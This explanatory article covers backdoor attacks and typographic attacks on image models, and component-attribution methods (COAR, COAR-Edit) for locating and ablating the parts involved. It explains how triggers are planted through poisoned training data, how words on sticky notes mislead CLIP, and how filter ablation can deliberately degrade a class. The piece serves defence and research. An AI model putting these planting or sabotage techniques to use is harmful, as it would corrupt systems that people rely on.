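# Locating backdoor and typographic attacks inside neural networks with component attributions

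## The two attacks and the parts of a network

Backdoor attacks and typographic attacks both make an image-recognition system give a wrong answer. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a neural network's training so that a particular pattern in a picture causes the error. In a typographic attack, the attacker leaves the network unchanged but places a written word in the scene, and the network labels the picture with the word instead of the object. Either attack has to work through some of the network's internal parts, and a defender who can find those parts can try switching them off. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) proposed one way to find them, called component attribution, which scores every part by its effect on a prediction, and they tried it on both attacks.

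### Backdoors

The simplest backdoor starts with a small patch on some of the training images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label, and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers agree with the labels. Because that corner is dark in every ordinary image, the bright pixel reliably predicts the wrong label, and the network learns a detector for it alongside its detectors for digits. The planted behaviour is called the *backdoor*, and the pattern that sets it off is called the *trigger*.

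Gu and colleagues repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. In the worst case, the network failed to give the attacker's label for 0.09% of the images with the trigger. Its error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the attack, and for some pairs it was slightly lower.

A buyer who wants to check a network runs it on images kept back from training and counts the right answers. None of those images contains the trigger, so the planted behaviour never appears and the score looks normal. The same held when Gu and colleagues moved to photographs of U.S. traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, and labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square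 as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Anyone involved in training a network can plant a backdoor in it. Gu and colleagues considered a company that trains networks for customers and a stranger who uploads a trained network to a public repository. Retraining a downloaded network for a new task does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When they took a backdoored network trained on U.S. traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

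In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues assume much the same attacker, someone who takes a public model, trains it further on data of which a small part carries the trigger, and publishes the result. They poisoned 3% of the training images. Their triggers included a visible patch, faint noise spread over the whole image, and a slight warping of the image. A person inspecting the images would not easily notice the noise or the warping.

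### CLIP and written words

Typographic attacks concern a different type of model. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned images so that an image's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions.

This makes it possible to classify images into categories for which nobody has trained a classifier, a procedure known as *zero-shot classification*. The user writes one candidate caption per category, say "an image of a clock" and "an image of a taxi", and the model picks the caption whose vector lies closest to that of the image. With $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the caption of category $k$, the prediction for an image $x$ is

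$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_k)\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

This procedure allows a model to match an image to its caption using either the object or writing in the picture, and both help with captioned web images. A photograph of a cereal box shows the brand name, and its caption probably repeats it. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggested that CLIP's bias towards text arises because text on products and signs often appears right beside the thing it names. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) measured the overlap between captions and text in images in LAION-2B, a large public set of captioned images on which developers have trained several open versions of CLIP. Around half of its images contain text, and around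 30% of the caption words appear in that text. The same study trained new CLIP models on different selections from LAION and found that captions that repeat text in the image readily produce the bias.

A typographic attack changes how a model labels an image by adding written words to it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a photograph of a chihuahua was labeled "Chihuahua" with a probability of 17.5%, the highest of any category, followed by other dog breeds. With the word "pizza" written over the same photograph eight times, the probability was 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua".

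The attack comes from that article, by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021). According to its credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that the model was learning to read and proposed the attacks. Goh and colleagues were studying single neurons in CLIP and had found some that respond to a concept in any form. One, for example, responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. If a word can activate the same neuron as an object, it can stand in for that object. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so adding the string to a picture of a dog can make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. In the best-known case, which The Decoder reported at the time, the model classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

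Goh and colleagues also measured how often this works on 1,000 ordinary photographs, using a simple classifier on top of CLIP's image features. Writing "trash" on the image produced the label "waste container" in 95.4% of cases. "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2%, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%. The writing changed about 8% of the pixels. These rates come from one early model and from words the team picked because they worked well, so they don't show how often the attack works on average.

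The following year Materzyńska and colleagues collected 180 photographs of 20 objects with 8 misleading words, a small set that researchers still use to test defences. They also tested whether CLIP can read unfamiliar strings of letters. Given a picture of a random string, the model picked the matching string from 20,000 candidates 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real English words. The random strings had presumably never appeared in its training photographs, so it must read partly by recognising letters rather than the overall look of familiar words. This is mildly encouraging for attempts to locate reading in particular parts of the network.

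*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on the current state of the problem. It contains photographs of 1,162 scenes, each with an object and an unrelated word on a sticky note, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The note lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by an average of 26 percentage points. Accuracy fell much further in OpenAI's own models, from 99.1% to 40.1% in one widely used version (ViT-L-14). Among chatbots that build on an image encoder, the smaller LLaVA models, which use one of OpenAI's CLIP models, lost between 39 and 59 points, while GPT-4o lost fewer than 3. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) applies the attack outside a benchmark, using printed stickers against a household robot that relies on CLIP.

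Westerhoff and colleagues also compared models of the same design trained on different data. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of web images scored 88.7% on the attacked photographs. Another scored only 71.2% after training on a selection from that pool, the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as close matches. This fits the finding in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* that the highest-rated pairs in LAION-2B are mostly ones where the caption repeats text in the image. Selecting data with a model that reads text in images seems to train the new model to read it too.

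A backdoor is planted by an attacker and is of no use to the model's owner, so removing it perfectly would take away nothing the owner wants. A typographic attack exploits the model's ability to read, which it acquired in normal training. The owner may well want that ability, for example to tell apart two medicine boxes that differ only in their labels. Switching off the parts used for reading will therefore remove some legitimate use along with the attack. Planting a backdoor requires access to the training data or the weights, while a typographic attack requires, in OpenAI's words, "no more technology than pen and paper".

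### Components and ablation

A *component* is a part of a network that one can switch off separately. *Ablation* means switching a component off, usually by setting its weights or output to zero. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network. Shah and colleagues point out that the same model can be divided into large blocks, smaller units within those blocks, or single weights.

Gu and colleagues attacked convolutional networks, in which the usual component is the *convolution filter*, a small block of weights that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results, which gives a map of where some pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to things like edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. Shah and colleagues count 2,306 filters in ResNet-18,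 a small convolutional network. They ablate a filter by setting all its weights to zero, which makes its map the same for every image.

Gu and colleagues found early evidence that a backdoor can be located in a few such places. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters appeared to do nothing except detect the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because the sticker appears there at many sizes and angles. But their last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons (single values in a layer's output) that became active only when the sticker was present. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 in the network retrained on Swedish signs, accuracy on images with the trigger fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, which showed that the neurons carried the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so changing even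 a well-chosen group of neurons can have side effects.

Many CLIP models use a transformer as their image encoder instead. It cuts the image into small squares and represents each by a vector, called a *patch token*. It also adds a vector that doesn't correspond to any square, called the *class token*. The network updates all these vectors layer by layer, and CLIP uses the final state of the class token as its summary of the image. A written word in the image can therefore affect the prediction only through the class token.

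Each layer contains two sorts of machinery. An *attention head* gathers information from some tokens and writes it to others: for every token it computes a set of weights over all the tokens, adding up to one, and passes on a mixture in those proportions. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a block that processes each token separately, so it can rework what a token already holds but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the image. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, write the path of the class token through layer $\ell$ as

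$$z^{\ell} = h^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}(h^{\ell}), \qquad h^{\ell+1} = z^{\ell} + \sum_i H_{i,\ell},$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the class token on entering the layer and $H_{i,\ell}$ is what head $i$ adds to it. Since the contributions of the heads simply add up, one can strike out a single term and leave the others standing. This is how Hufe and colleagues ablate a head. They set $H_{i,\ell}$ to zero for the class token only, and the head goes on serving the patch tokens as before.

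Shah and colleagues work with the weights. In their transformer experiments, a component is one row of a weight matrix. The model they studied has 82,944 of these rows, and zeroing one affects every token that passes through it. Results from the two procedures are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same model.

Ablation also has a drawback that applies to both. The later layers were trained with the component in place and may never have received a zero from it. Shah and colleagues write that "ablation is not removal", meaning that it pushes the network's internal values outside the range they had in training. A change in the output after an ablation may therefore come from losing what the component did or from these unusual values.

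### Measuring an attack and a defence

*Clean accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on unaltered images. *Attacked accuracy* is the same measure on images that carry the trigger or the written text. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked images for which the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Some researchers, including Goh and colleagues, leave out images whose true label is already that answer.

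Evaluating a defence requires at least one measure on clean inputs and one on attacked inputs. Clean accuracy alone cannot show whether a backdoor remains, because a backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. A measure on attacked inputs alone is too easy to satisfy, because ablating every component would stop any attack but leave the model useless. Abdelraheem and colleagues report both measures for a defence that subtracts an estimate of the backdoor from the weights. In one of their backdoored CLIP models, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.96% to 0.02% and clean accuracy from 88.8% to 85.6%.

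In one common test, attacked accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100%. Westerhoff and colleagues give the CLIP-type models only two candidate labels, the object and the written word, so an attacked accuracy of 40% means that the models chose the written word the other 60% of the time. With more candidates, a model can stop giving the attacker's answer and still be wrong, in which case a low attack success rate makes the defence look better than it is.

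Even a perfect repair would probably not raise attacked accuracy to the level of clean accuracy, because a sticker also hides part of the object. In the traffic-sign tests of Gu and colleagues, a network with no backdoor scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the yellow square, so 82% is roughly what a perfect repair could reach. Westerhoff and colleagues avoid this problem by using *paired examples*, the same images with and without the attack. They made a second version of each photograph by painting over the writing in the colour of the note. The blank note stays in place, so any difference between the two predictions comes from the word.

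## Estimating what each component contributes by switching off random subsets

Ablating a network's components one at a time is simple, but an attack may work through several of them at once, and there are soon too many combinations to try. For example, the 2,306 filters of ResNet-18 form about 2.7 million pairs. In COAR (component attribution via regression), Shah and colleagues ablate many random subsets, record the result each time, and fit a formula that predicts the effect of ablating subsets they never tried.

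### Fitting a score to each component

To use COAR, an analyst needs a list of components, a way to ablate them, and a number that measures the model's output. For classifiers, Shah and colleagues use the *correct-class margin*, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class. The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. It is more useful here than accuracy because ablating most components individually doesn't change the predicted label but may still shift the margin a little.

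The procedure runs separately for each image $x$. The analyst draws a random subset $S$ containing a fixed share of the components, say 10%, ablates it, runs the network on $x$ and records the margin $y(x,S)$. After $m$ repetitions with subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, there is a table with $m$ rows, each showing which components were present and what the margin was. A linear regression then finds the score $w_i$ for each component $i$, and the intercept $b$, that minimise

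$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(b+\sum_{i\notin S_j} w_i - y(x,S_j)\Big)^2 .$$

These scores and the intercept are the component attribution for that image. The estimated margin after any new ablation is

$$\hat{y}(x,S) = b+\sum_{i\notin S} w_i .$$

The sum runs over the components that remain, so ablating $S$ changes the predicted margin by $-\sum_{i\in S} w_i$. A component with a positive score supports the correct answer, while removing one with a negative score raises the margin. On an image with a trigger or a misleading word, components with strongly negative scores are therefore suspect. COAR-Edit uses this to choose which components to ablate.

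Each score is roughly the average margin over the runs in which the component was present, minus the average over the runs in which it was absent. For the ResNet-18, Shah and colleagues used 50,000 runs with 10% of the filters ablated, so each filter was absent in about 5,000 of them. About 230 other filters were absent at the same time, but these varied from run to run, so their effects largely average out. The score therefore measures a filter's average effect in a network where about 10% of the other filters, chosen at random, are also ablated.

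### Two components that do the same job

This averaging matters most when one component can stand in for another. Suppose the output is 3 if component A or B is present, and 0 if both are gone. Removing only A or only B leaves the output at 3, so a test that removes one component at a time gives each an effect of 0, although the output depends entirely on the two of them.

Suppose we now fit a regression to all four combinations, weighted equally. The output averages 3 when A is present and 1.5 when it is absent, so A's score is the difference, 1.5. B's score is also 1.5. The output averages 2.25 over all four combinations. On average, one component is present, which contributes 1.5, so the intercept is 0.75.

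| Components present | True output | Prediction, all four cases weighted equally | Prediction, each component absent 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3.75 | 3.03 |
| A only | 3 | 2.25 | 2.73 |
| B only | 3 | 2.25 | 2.73 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.75 | 2.43 |

The regression shows that both components matter, but all four predictions are off by 0.75. With $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 when the component is present and 0 when it is absent, the exact formula for the output is $3a+3b-3ab$. A sum of separate scores cannot include the product $ab$, so no choice of scores can get all four cases right.

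Equal weighting means that each component is absent half the time, and few real networks would still work with half their components gone. If each of the two components is absent with probability $p$, independently of the other, the regression gives both a score of $3p$. This is the 1.5 found above when $p = 0.5$, but it falls to 0.3 when $p = 0.1$ and 0.15 when $p = 0.05$. The last column of the table shows the results for $p = 0.1$. Both components are missing together in just 1% of those runs, so the formula can have a small average error even though it predicts 2.43 for that case and the true value is 0.

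COAR can pick up redundant components, but when it switches off only a small share of components at a time, as it does in practice, it greatly understates the effect of removing all the redundant ones. If either of two filters is enough to detect a trigger, both may get weak scores, and a defender could overlook them.

### How well the scores predict new ablations

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers. The ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The other two, a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters and ViT-B/16, the transformer with 82,944 weight rows, were trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They ran 100,000 ablations per image on the ResNet-50 and 200,000 on ViT-B/16, each time removing 5% of the network's components.

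They chose what share of components to ablate by checking how much the ablations damaged the networks. Removing 15% of the filters cost the two ResNets a lot of accuracy, and scores fitted to such damaged networks may not describe the intact ones. The transformer lost less accuracy. Removing 1% changed the outputs little, which presumably leaves less for the regression to learn from.

To test the scores, they ablated new random subsets and measured the correlation between the true and predicted margins. A correlation is 1 when the two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation, calculated for each image and then averaged, was 0.65 for the ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters ablated.

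The predictions get worse when the new subsets are larger than those used for fitting. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.74 with 10% ablated to 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%. Shah and colleagues call this a graceful decline, which seems fair for that network. For the ResNet-50, the conference version of their paper reports a correlation of only 0.48 when the ablated share doubles from 5% to 10%. Scores fitted at 10% predicted large ablations better than scores fitted at 5%, but predicted small ablations worse. A defender who plans to remove few components would therefore want to fit with small subsets, but small subsets also hide redundancy between components.

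A correlation of 0.65 means that the scores account for about 42% of the variation in the margin across random ablations. That is a lot for a formula that only adds up separate effects, but more than half of the variation remains unexplained. The correlation also ignores errors in the level and scale of the predictions. In the example with A and B, the equally weighted regression reaches a correlation of 0.82 while missing every value by 0.75. The correlation is therefore better evidence that COAR can rank ablations than that it can predict how far the margin will move.

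The method also worked outside ordinary image classification. For the language model GPT-2, which has 64,512 components, the average correlation was 0.89 with 1% of the components ablated and 0.83 with 5%. When Phi-2, a small language model, answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.58. The test relevant to typographic attacks used the CLIP version of ViT-B/16 and photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues collected. The correlation in that test was close to 0.7 with 3% of the weight rows ablated.

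Shah and colleagues also looked at the images on which a particular filter scored highest. For some filters in the ResNet-50, these images shared an obvious theme, such as purple flowers or watch faces. For others, the images had nothing visible in common, so a filter that matters for one kind of image may also matter for very different kinds.

### Scores that need fewer runs

The obvious alternative to COAR is *leave-one-out*, which ablates each component alone and scores it by the drop in the margin. A faster method estimates this drop from the gradient, which measures how fast the margin changes when a weight changes slightly. It multiplies each component's gradient by the change that ablation would make to the component's weights, and it needs only one forward and backward pass to cover every component. The estimate assumes that the margin keeps changing at the same rate until the weights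 reach zero, which is often wrong.

Shah and colleagues compared COAR with both, and with two scores based on *integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The first, neuron conductance, measures how much of the prediction flows through a component. The second, internal influence, applies integrated gradients to the values inside the network, treating one layer's output as the next layer's input. The table gives the average correlation for each method, with 10% of the components ablated in the ResNet-18 and 5% in the other two networks.

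| Network | COAR | Leave-one-out | Gradient times weight change | Neuron conductance | Internal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

COAR does best in every comparison, but its lead over leave-one-out is much smaller on the transformer than on the ResNet-50. The test also favors COAR, because COAR fits its regression to random ablations of exactly the size used in the test. Leave-one-out measures a component's effect in an otherwise intact network, whereas the test removes more than a thousand components at once. Leave-one-out's correlation for the ResNet-50 drops to 0.10 when the ablated share rises to 10%. Removing a few dozen chosen filters, as a defender might, falls between these two cases, so COAR's advantage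 there may be smaller than the table suggests. The near-zero results for the integrated-gradient scores mostly show that these scores are unsuited to predicting the effects of ablations, which they weren't designed to do.

Shah and colleagues print the leave-one-out score as the margin after ablation minus the margin before, but then predict by adding up the scores of the components that remain. Implementing the method as printed would invert the predictions. The positive correlations they report suggest that their experiments used the correct sign.

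Researchers who study language models mostly use a relative of leave-one-out called *activation patching*. It needs two similar inputs, only one of which produces the behaviour of interest. Researchers run the model on both, copy one component's output from the run without the behaviour into the run with it, and measure how much the result changes. For example, with a photograph of a clock next to a note that reads "taxi", one could copy in a component's output from the same photograph with a blank note. The later layers then receive a value from an ordinary image instead of an unfamiliar zero. Shah and colleagues point out that, unlike activation patching, their version of leave-one-out changes weights instead of activations (the values a component puts out) and measures a different output.

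Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two methods that score all components together. The first multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient, averaged over several points on the straight line between the two inputs. The second replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit for the output backwards from layer to layer, and needs only one backward pass.

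Averaging the gradient over several points can help with redundancy. If the output in the example of A and B also follows $3a+3b-3ab$ for values between 0 and 1, the gradient for each component is zero when both are fully present, which is as misleading as the leave-one-out result. The average gradient along the line from both absent to both present is 1.5 for each component.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also computes scores by passing credit backwards, for the attention heads and MLP neurons of a language model with 8 billion parameters. It tests the scores by ablating or restoring the top-ranked components step by step and tracking the model's confidence in its answer. The baselines include gradients and attribution patching (the gradient approximation of activation patching) but no regression on random subsets, so the results don't show how these newer scores compare with COAR.

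### Cost and milder ablations

Every ablation in COAR requires one run of the network per image. Scoring twenty images on the ResNet-18 with the full 50,000 ablations takes a million runs, which is manageable for a small network. Scoring the same images on ViT-B/16 takes four million. Shah and colleagues used a cluster of machines with nine data-centre GPUs each.

COAR also works with far fewer ablations than the main comparison used. On CIFAR-10, using only a fifth of them lowered the correlation from 0.70 to 0.65, and COAR still beat leave-one-out with a tenth. On the ResNet-50, it stayed ahead with a fifth, or 20,000 ablations. Leave-one-out needs 22,720 runs there, one for each filter, so COAR gave better predictions with slightly fewer runs. This is stronger evidence for the method than the main comparison, in which COAR had more than four times as many runs as leave-one-out.

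The regression can still require too much computation for models that take many steps to produce one output. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) rejects it for this reason for image generators, which build a picture through repeated refinement. The paper instead multiplies each weight by its gradient, which is essentially the gradient score in the table above. That score reached correlations of only 0.17 to 0.54 on the three classifiers, so it may be much less accurate than the regression.

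Shah and colleagues also tried a milder ablation on the ResNet-18, halving a component's activations instead of setting them to zero. The network's outputs stayed close to the originals even with 30% of the filters affected. The correlation between predicted and true margins was above 0.75 for most shares of filters between 1% and 40%. The attribution scores were similar to those from zeroing and also predicted its effects.

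One advantage of halving is that it allows much larger subsets. When each run ablates 40% of the filters, two redundant filters are both ablated in about 16% of runs, compared with 1% when each run ablates 10%. But halving both may not change the answer, so this wouldn't necessarily reveal them.

### Faster and non-linear successors

The most direct way to reduce the number of measurements COAR needs is to assume that only a few components matter. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did this for attention heads. As in COAR, they ablated random subsets and fitted a linear regression, but they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute scores, which pushes most scores to exactly zero. If $k$ of $N$ heads matter and their effects add up, then in theory roughly $k\log(N/k)$ measurements should be enough. They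 also ablated each head about equally often, because purely random draws measure some heads more often than others. Shah and colleagues had suggested that choosing the subsets more carefully might help.

Bair and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind school-level mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 1,024 heads. Ablating the five heads their method picked after 100 evaluations lowered accuracy by 48.4 percentage points. Testing heads one at a time took 1,024 evaluations, and ablating the five it picked lowered accuracy by 47.9 points. A step-by-step search took 5,120 evaluations, and ablating the heads it picked lowered accuracy by 55.4 points. The 48.4-point drop seems to come from a lucky draw, since the 100-evaluation version averaged 40.6 points over three repeats.

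These numbers are hard to compare with COAR's. Each evaluation here measures the model's accuracy on 100 questions, and the method produces one set of scores for the whole task, while COAR produces separate scores for each image. The sign is also reversed. Bair and colleagues score the absence of each head, so a large negative score marks a head that the task needs.

Their method is also better at damaging an ability than at identifying the heads behind it. With 100 evaluations it found, on average, one of the two heads that one-at-a-time ablation ranked highest, and with 300 it found about two thirds of them. Some of the heads it returned were necessary for almost everything. Removing one such head in the second layer lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics and 38 points on general language tests. Bair and colleagues filtered these heads out, and a defender would have to do the same.

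Avoiding a new regression for every input could also reduce computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains one scoring function on many examples, using the model's attention weights as input, and then applies it to new examples with little further computation. The function scores the pieces of text that a language model draws on, so it would need to be adapted to score components.

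None of this helps with components whose effects don't simply sum. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that COAR's linear form leaves out the relations between components. Shah and colleagues proposed decision trees as a possible remedy, and Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) have since used them in *ProxySPEX*. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether A is present and, if not, whether B is. A small tree can reproduce the example of A and B exactly.

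Like COAR, ProxySPEX starts from random ablations, but it fits a long series of small trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. It then converts the trees into a list of effects for single components and groups, and keeps the largest effects. A group is *redundant* if its joint effect is smaller than the sum of its components' separate effects, as with A and B, and *synergistic* if its joint effect is larger.

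Butler and colleagues applied this to the attention heads of the same Llama model on history questions, taking three layers (96 heads) at a time. They removed the heads that seemed least important and checked how many questions the model still got right. In early, middle and late layers, accuracy stayed higher when they chose the heads with ProxySPEX than with a linear fit. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer.

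The trees work well when the members of an important group also have individual effects. Butler and colleagues found this to be common when they masked parts of a model's input, and the trees did worse in simulations where it wasn't true. It would not be true, for example, of two components whose output is high when exactly one of them is present. Neither component has an effect on average, so the tree has no signal it can use to find the pair.

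Whether modeling interactions is worth the extra runs seems to depend on the purpose. Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics. Their linear method, with 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, found five heads whose removal lowered the score by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX, with 500 evaluations over just 96 heads, found five whose removal lowered it by 41.9. The original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 evaluations, so this comparison does not test the method at its best. Still, it suggests that a linear fit is enough to find a few heads with strong individual effects. Modeling pairs could matter more for redundant trigger detectors, which are harder to find.

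Scale is the main obstacle to using such methods on the networks in this field. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, make the same objection to COAR's additive scores and fit a small non-linear network that can represent the joint effects of pairs and triplets. They made 50,000 small random changes to each particle jet, altering the input particles rather than the network's components, with at most 32 particles per jet. The fit explained about 99% of the variation in the output of one type of transformer, but only about 85% for a standard eight-block one. A ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters and about 258 million pairs of them, far more than they or Butler and colleagues tried.

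## Choosing components to remove: tests on a planted trigger and on written text

COAR scores every component separately for each image, but a defender needs one list of components to remove for all images. COAR-Edit, a rule that Shah and colleagues added to COAR's regression, produces this list from a few examples. It compares each component's scores on attacked images with its scores on clean versions of the same images, and picks the components that score much lower under attack. Shah and colleagues tested it on a backdoor they had planted and on written words that mislead CLIP.

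### How COAR-Edit picks components

The user supplies a small set of *target examples*, on which the network should change its behaviour, and a small set of *reference examples*, on which it should not. To counter an attack, the user chooses target examples that carry the trigger or the text, and uses their clean counterparts as reference examples. Shah and colleagues call a removal effective if it moves the margin by at least a chosen amount $\delta$ on average over images like the targets, and by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ over images like the references. The choice of components determines the direction of the movement, but the definition counts movement in either direction, so a removal that made the network do worse on attacked images would also satisfy it.

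That choice takes three steps. COAR first computes a full set of scores for every target and reference image. For each component $i$, the user then calculates

$$t_i = \frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(T)}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(R)}{n_R}}},$$

where $\mu_i(T)$ and $\sigma_i^2(T)$ are the mean and variance of the component's scores over the $n_T$ target images, and $\mu_i(R)$, $\sigma_i^2(R)$ and $n_R$ are the same quantities for the reference images. This is the two-sample $t$-statistic from introductory statistics: the difference between two averages, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Finally, the user ablates the $k$ components with the most negative values. To lower the margin on the target images instead, one ablates the components with the most positive values.

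Suppose a filter has a mean score of −0.40 on ten images with a trigger and 0.02 on the same ten without it, with variances of 0.04 and 0.01. Then

$$t = \frac{-0.40-0.02}{\sqrt{0.04/10+0.01/10}} = \frac{-0.42}{0.071} \approx -5.9.$$

COAR predicts that ablating this filter would raise the margin by 0.40 on attacked images and lower it by 0.02 on clean ones, so it is a good candidate for removal. If the filter had scored −0.40 on both sets, $t$ would be zero and COAR-Edit would leave it in place, since its harm would be unrelated to the trigger.

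The statistic has two weaknesses as a way of choosing filters. It depends on the two means only through their difference, and a small, consistent difference can score as high as a large, variable one. The table compares the filter above with two other invented filters, again with ten images in each set.

| What the filter does | Mean score, attacked | Mean score, clean | Variances | $t$ | Predicted effect of ablating it |
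|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the trigger | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0.04 and 0.01 | −5.9 | Attacked margin rises by 0.40, clean margin falls by 0.02 |
| Detects a useful feature that the trigger covers up | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.04 and 0.01 | −5.9 | Attacked margin stays the same, clean margin falls by 0.42 |
| Has a tiny but steady effect | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.0001 and 0.0001 | −8.9 | Attacked margin rises by 0.04, clean margin stays the same |

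Ablating the second filter would only do harm, yet that filter ties with the trigger detector in the ranking. The third filter ranks above both, although ablating it would have little effect. A defender could screen out such filters by also requiring a strongly negative mean score on the attacked images, but COAR-Edit does not require this.

The formula also treats the two sets as unrelated, although for an attack they contain two versions of the same images. A paired test would use the difference within each pair, which removes the variation that both versions share. If the filter's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.5, the paired statistic in the worked case would be −7.7 instead of −5.9. The two-sample test loses some information here, but it also works when no pairs exist.

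### Where to stop

The statistic ranks the components but doesn't determine how many to remove. Shah and colleagues leave that number, $k$, to the user and suggest choosing it by cross-validation. The user can keep some attacked and clean images out of the selection, ablate the top component, then the top two, and so on, and measure accuracy on both kinds of image each time. A sensible $k$ is where accuracy on the attacked images stops rising or accuracy on the clean images begins to fall. Each value of $k$ needs only one run of the model per held-out image, so trying hundreds of values takes little compute compared with the regressions.

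This check also makes up for some of the faults in the scores. The additive formula may mispredict the effect of removing 25 filters together, but the validation run ablates those filters and measures the effect directly. If the list contains many filters like the second one in the table, the defender will see clean accuracy drop.

COAR-Edit helps less with redundant detectors, which tend to get weak scores. It chooses all $k$ components using scores from the original network, so a backup detector still ranks low even after the filter it duplicates is removed. One could ablate a few components, run COAR again on the edited network and repeat, but every round would take as much computation as the first.

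Shah and colleagues also used this rule for several edits that involve no attacker. The ImageNet ResNet-50 had labelled a photograph of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. They corrected this by ablating 3 of the network's 22,720 filters, chosen with that photograph as the only target and 50 random images as references. They repeated the procedure separately for every validation image the network got wrong and corrected each one, which reduced overall accuracy by a median of 0.2 percentage points. They also reversed the ranking to lower accuracy on a single class. Removing eight filters cut accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left average accuracy unchanged. Someone with access to the weights could use the same method to cause harm.

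Two of the repairs closely resemble removing a backdoor, because in each case the network had accidentally learned a misleading cue from its training images. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto other backgrounds, waterbirds mostly appear over water, and a network trained on it identified only 64% of waterbirds correctly when they appeared over land. With ten such pictures as targets and ten others as references, ablating 210 filters raised this to 83%. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, a network that classified people as blond or not was correct for only 47% of blond men. Ablating 26 filters raised this to 85%, but accuracy over the whole test set fell by 5 points. A misleading cue from ordinary photographs can overlap with features that the network needs elsewhere, so removing it may reduce overall accuracy more than removing an artificial trigger would.

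### The blue square

For the backdoor test, Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a modified version of CIFAR-10. They added a small blue square to the upper left corner of half the training images in the "airplane" class, about 2,500 images or 5% of the training set. They did not change the labels, so every training image with a square showed an airplane.

Gu and colleagues, by contrast, gave their doctored images a wrong label. A network trained on a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" has to learn to let the sticker override the sign. The ResNet-18's training data contained no frogs with a blue square, so the network only had to learn that the square goes with airplanes, not that it overrides a frog. An attack with true labels is harder to spot because the data contains no mislabelled images, but it usually produces a weaker backdoor.

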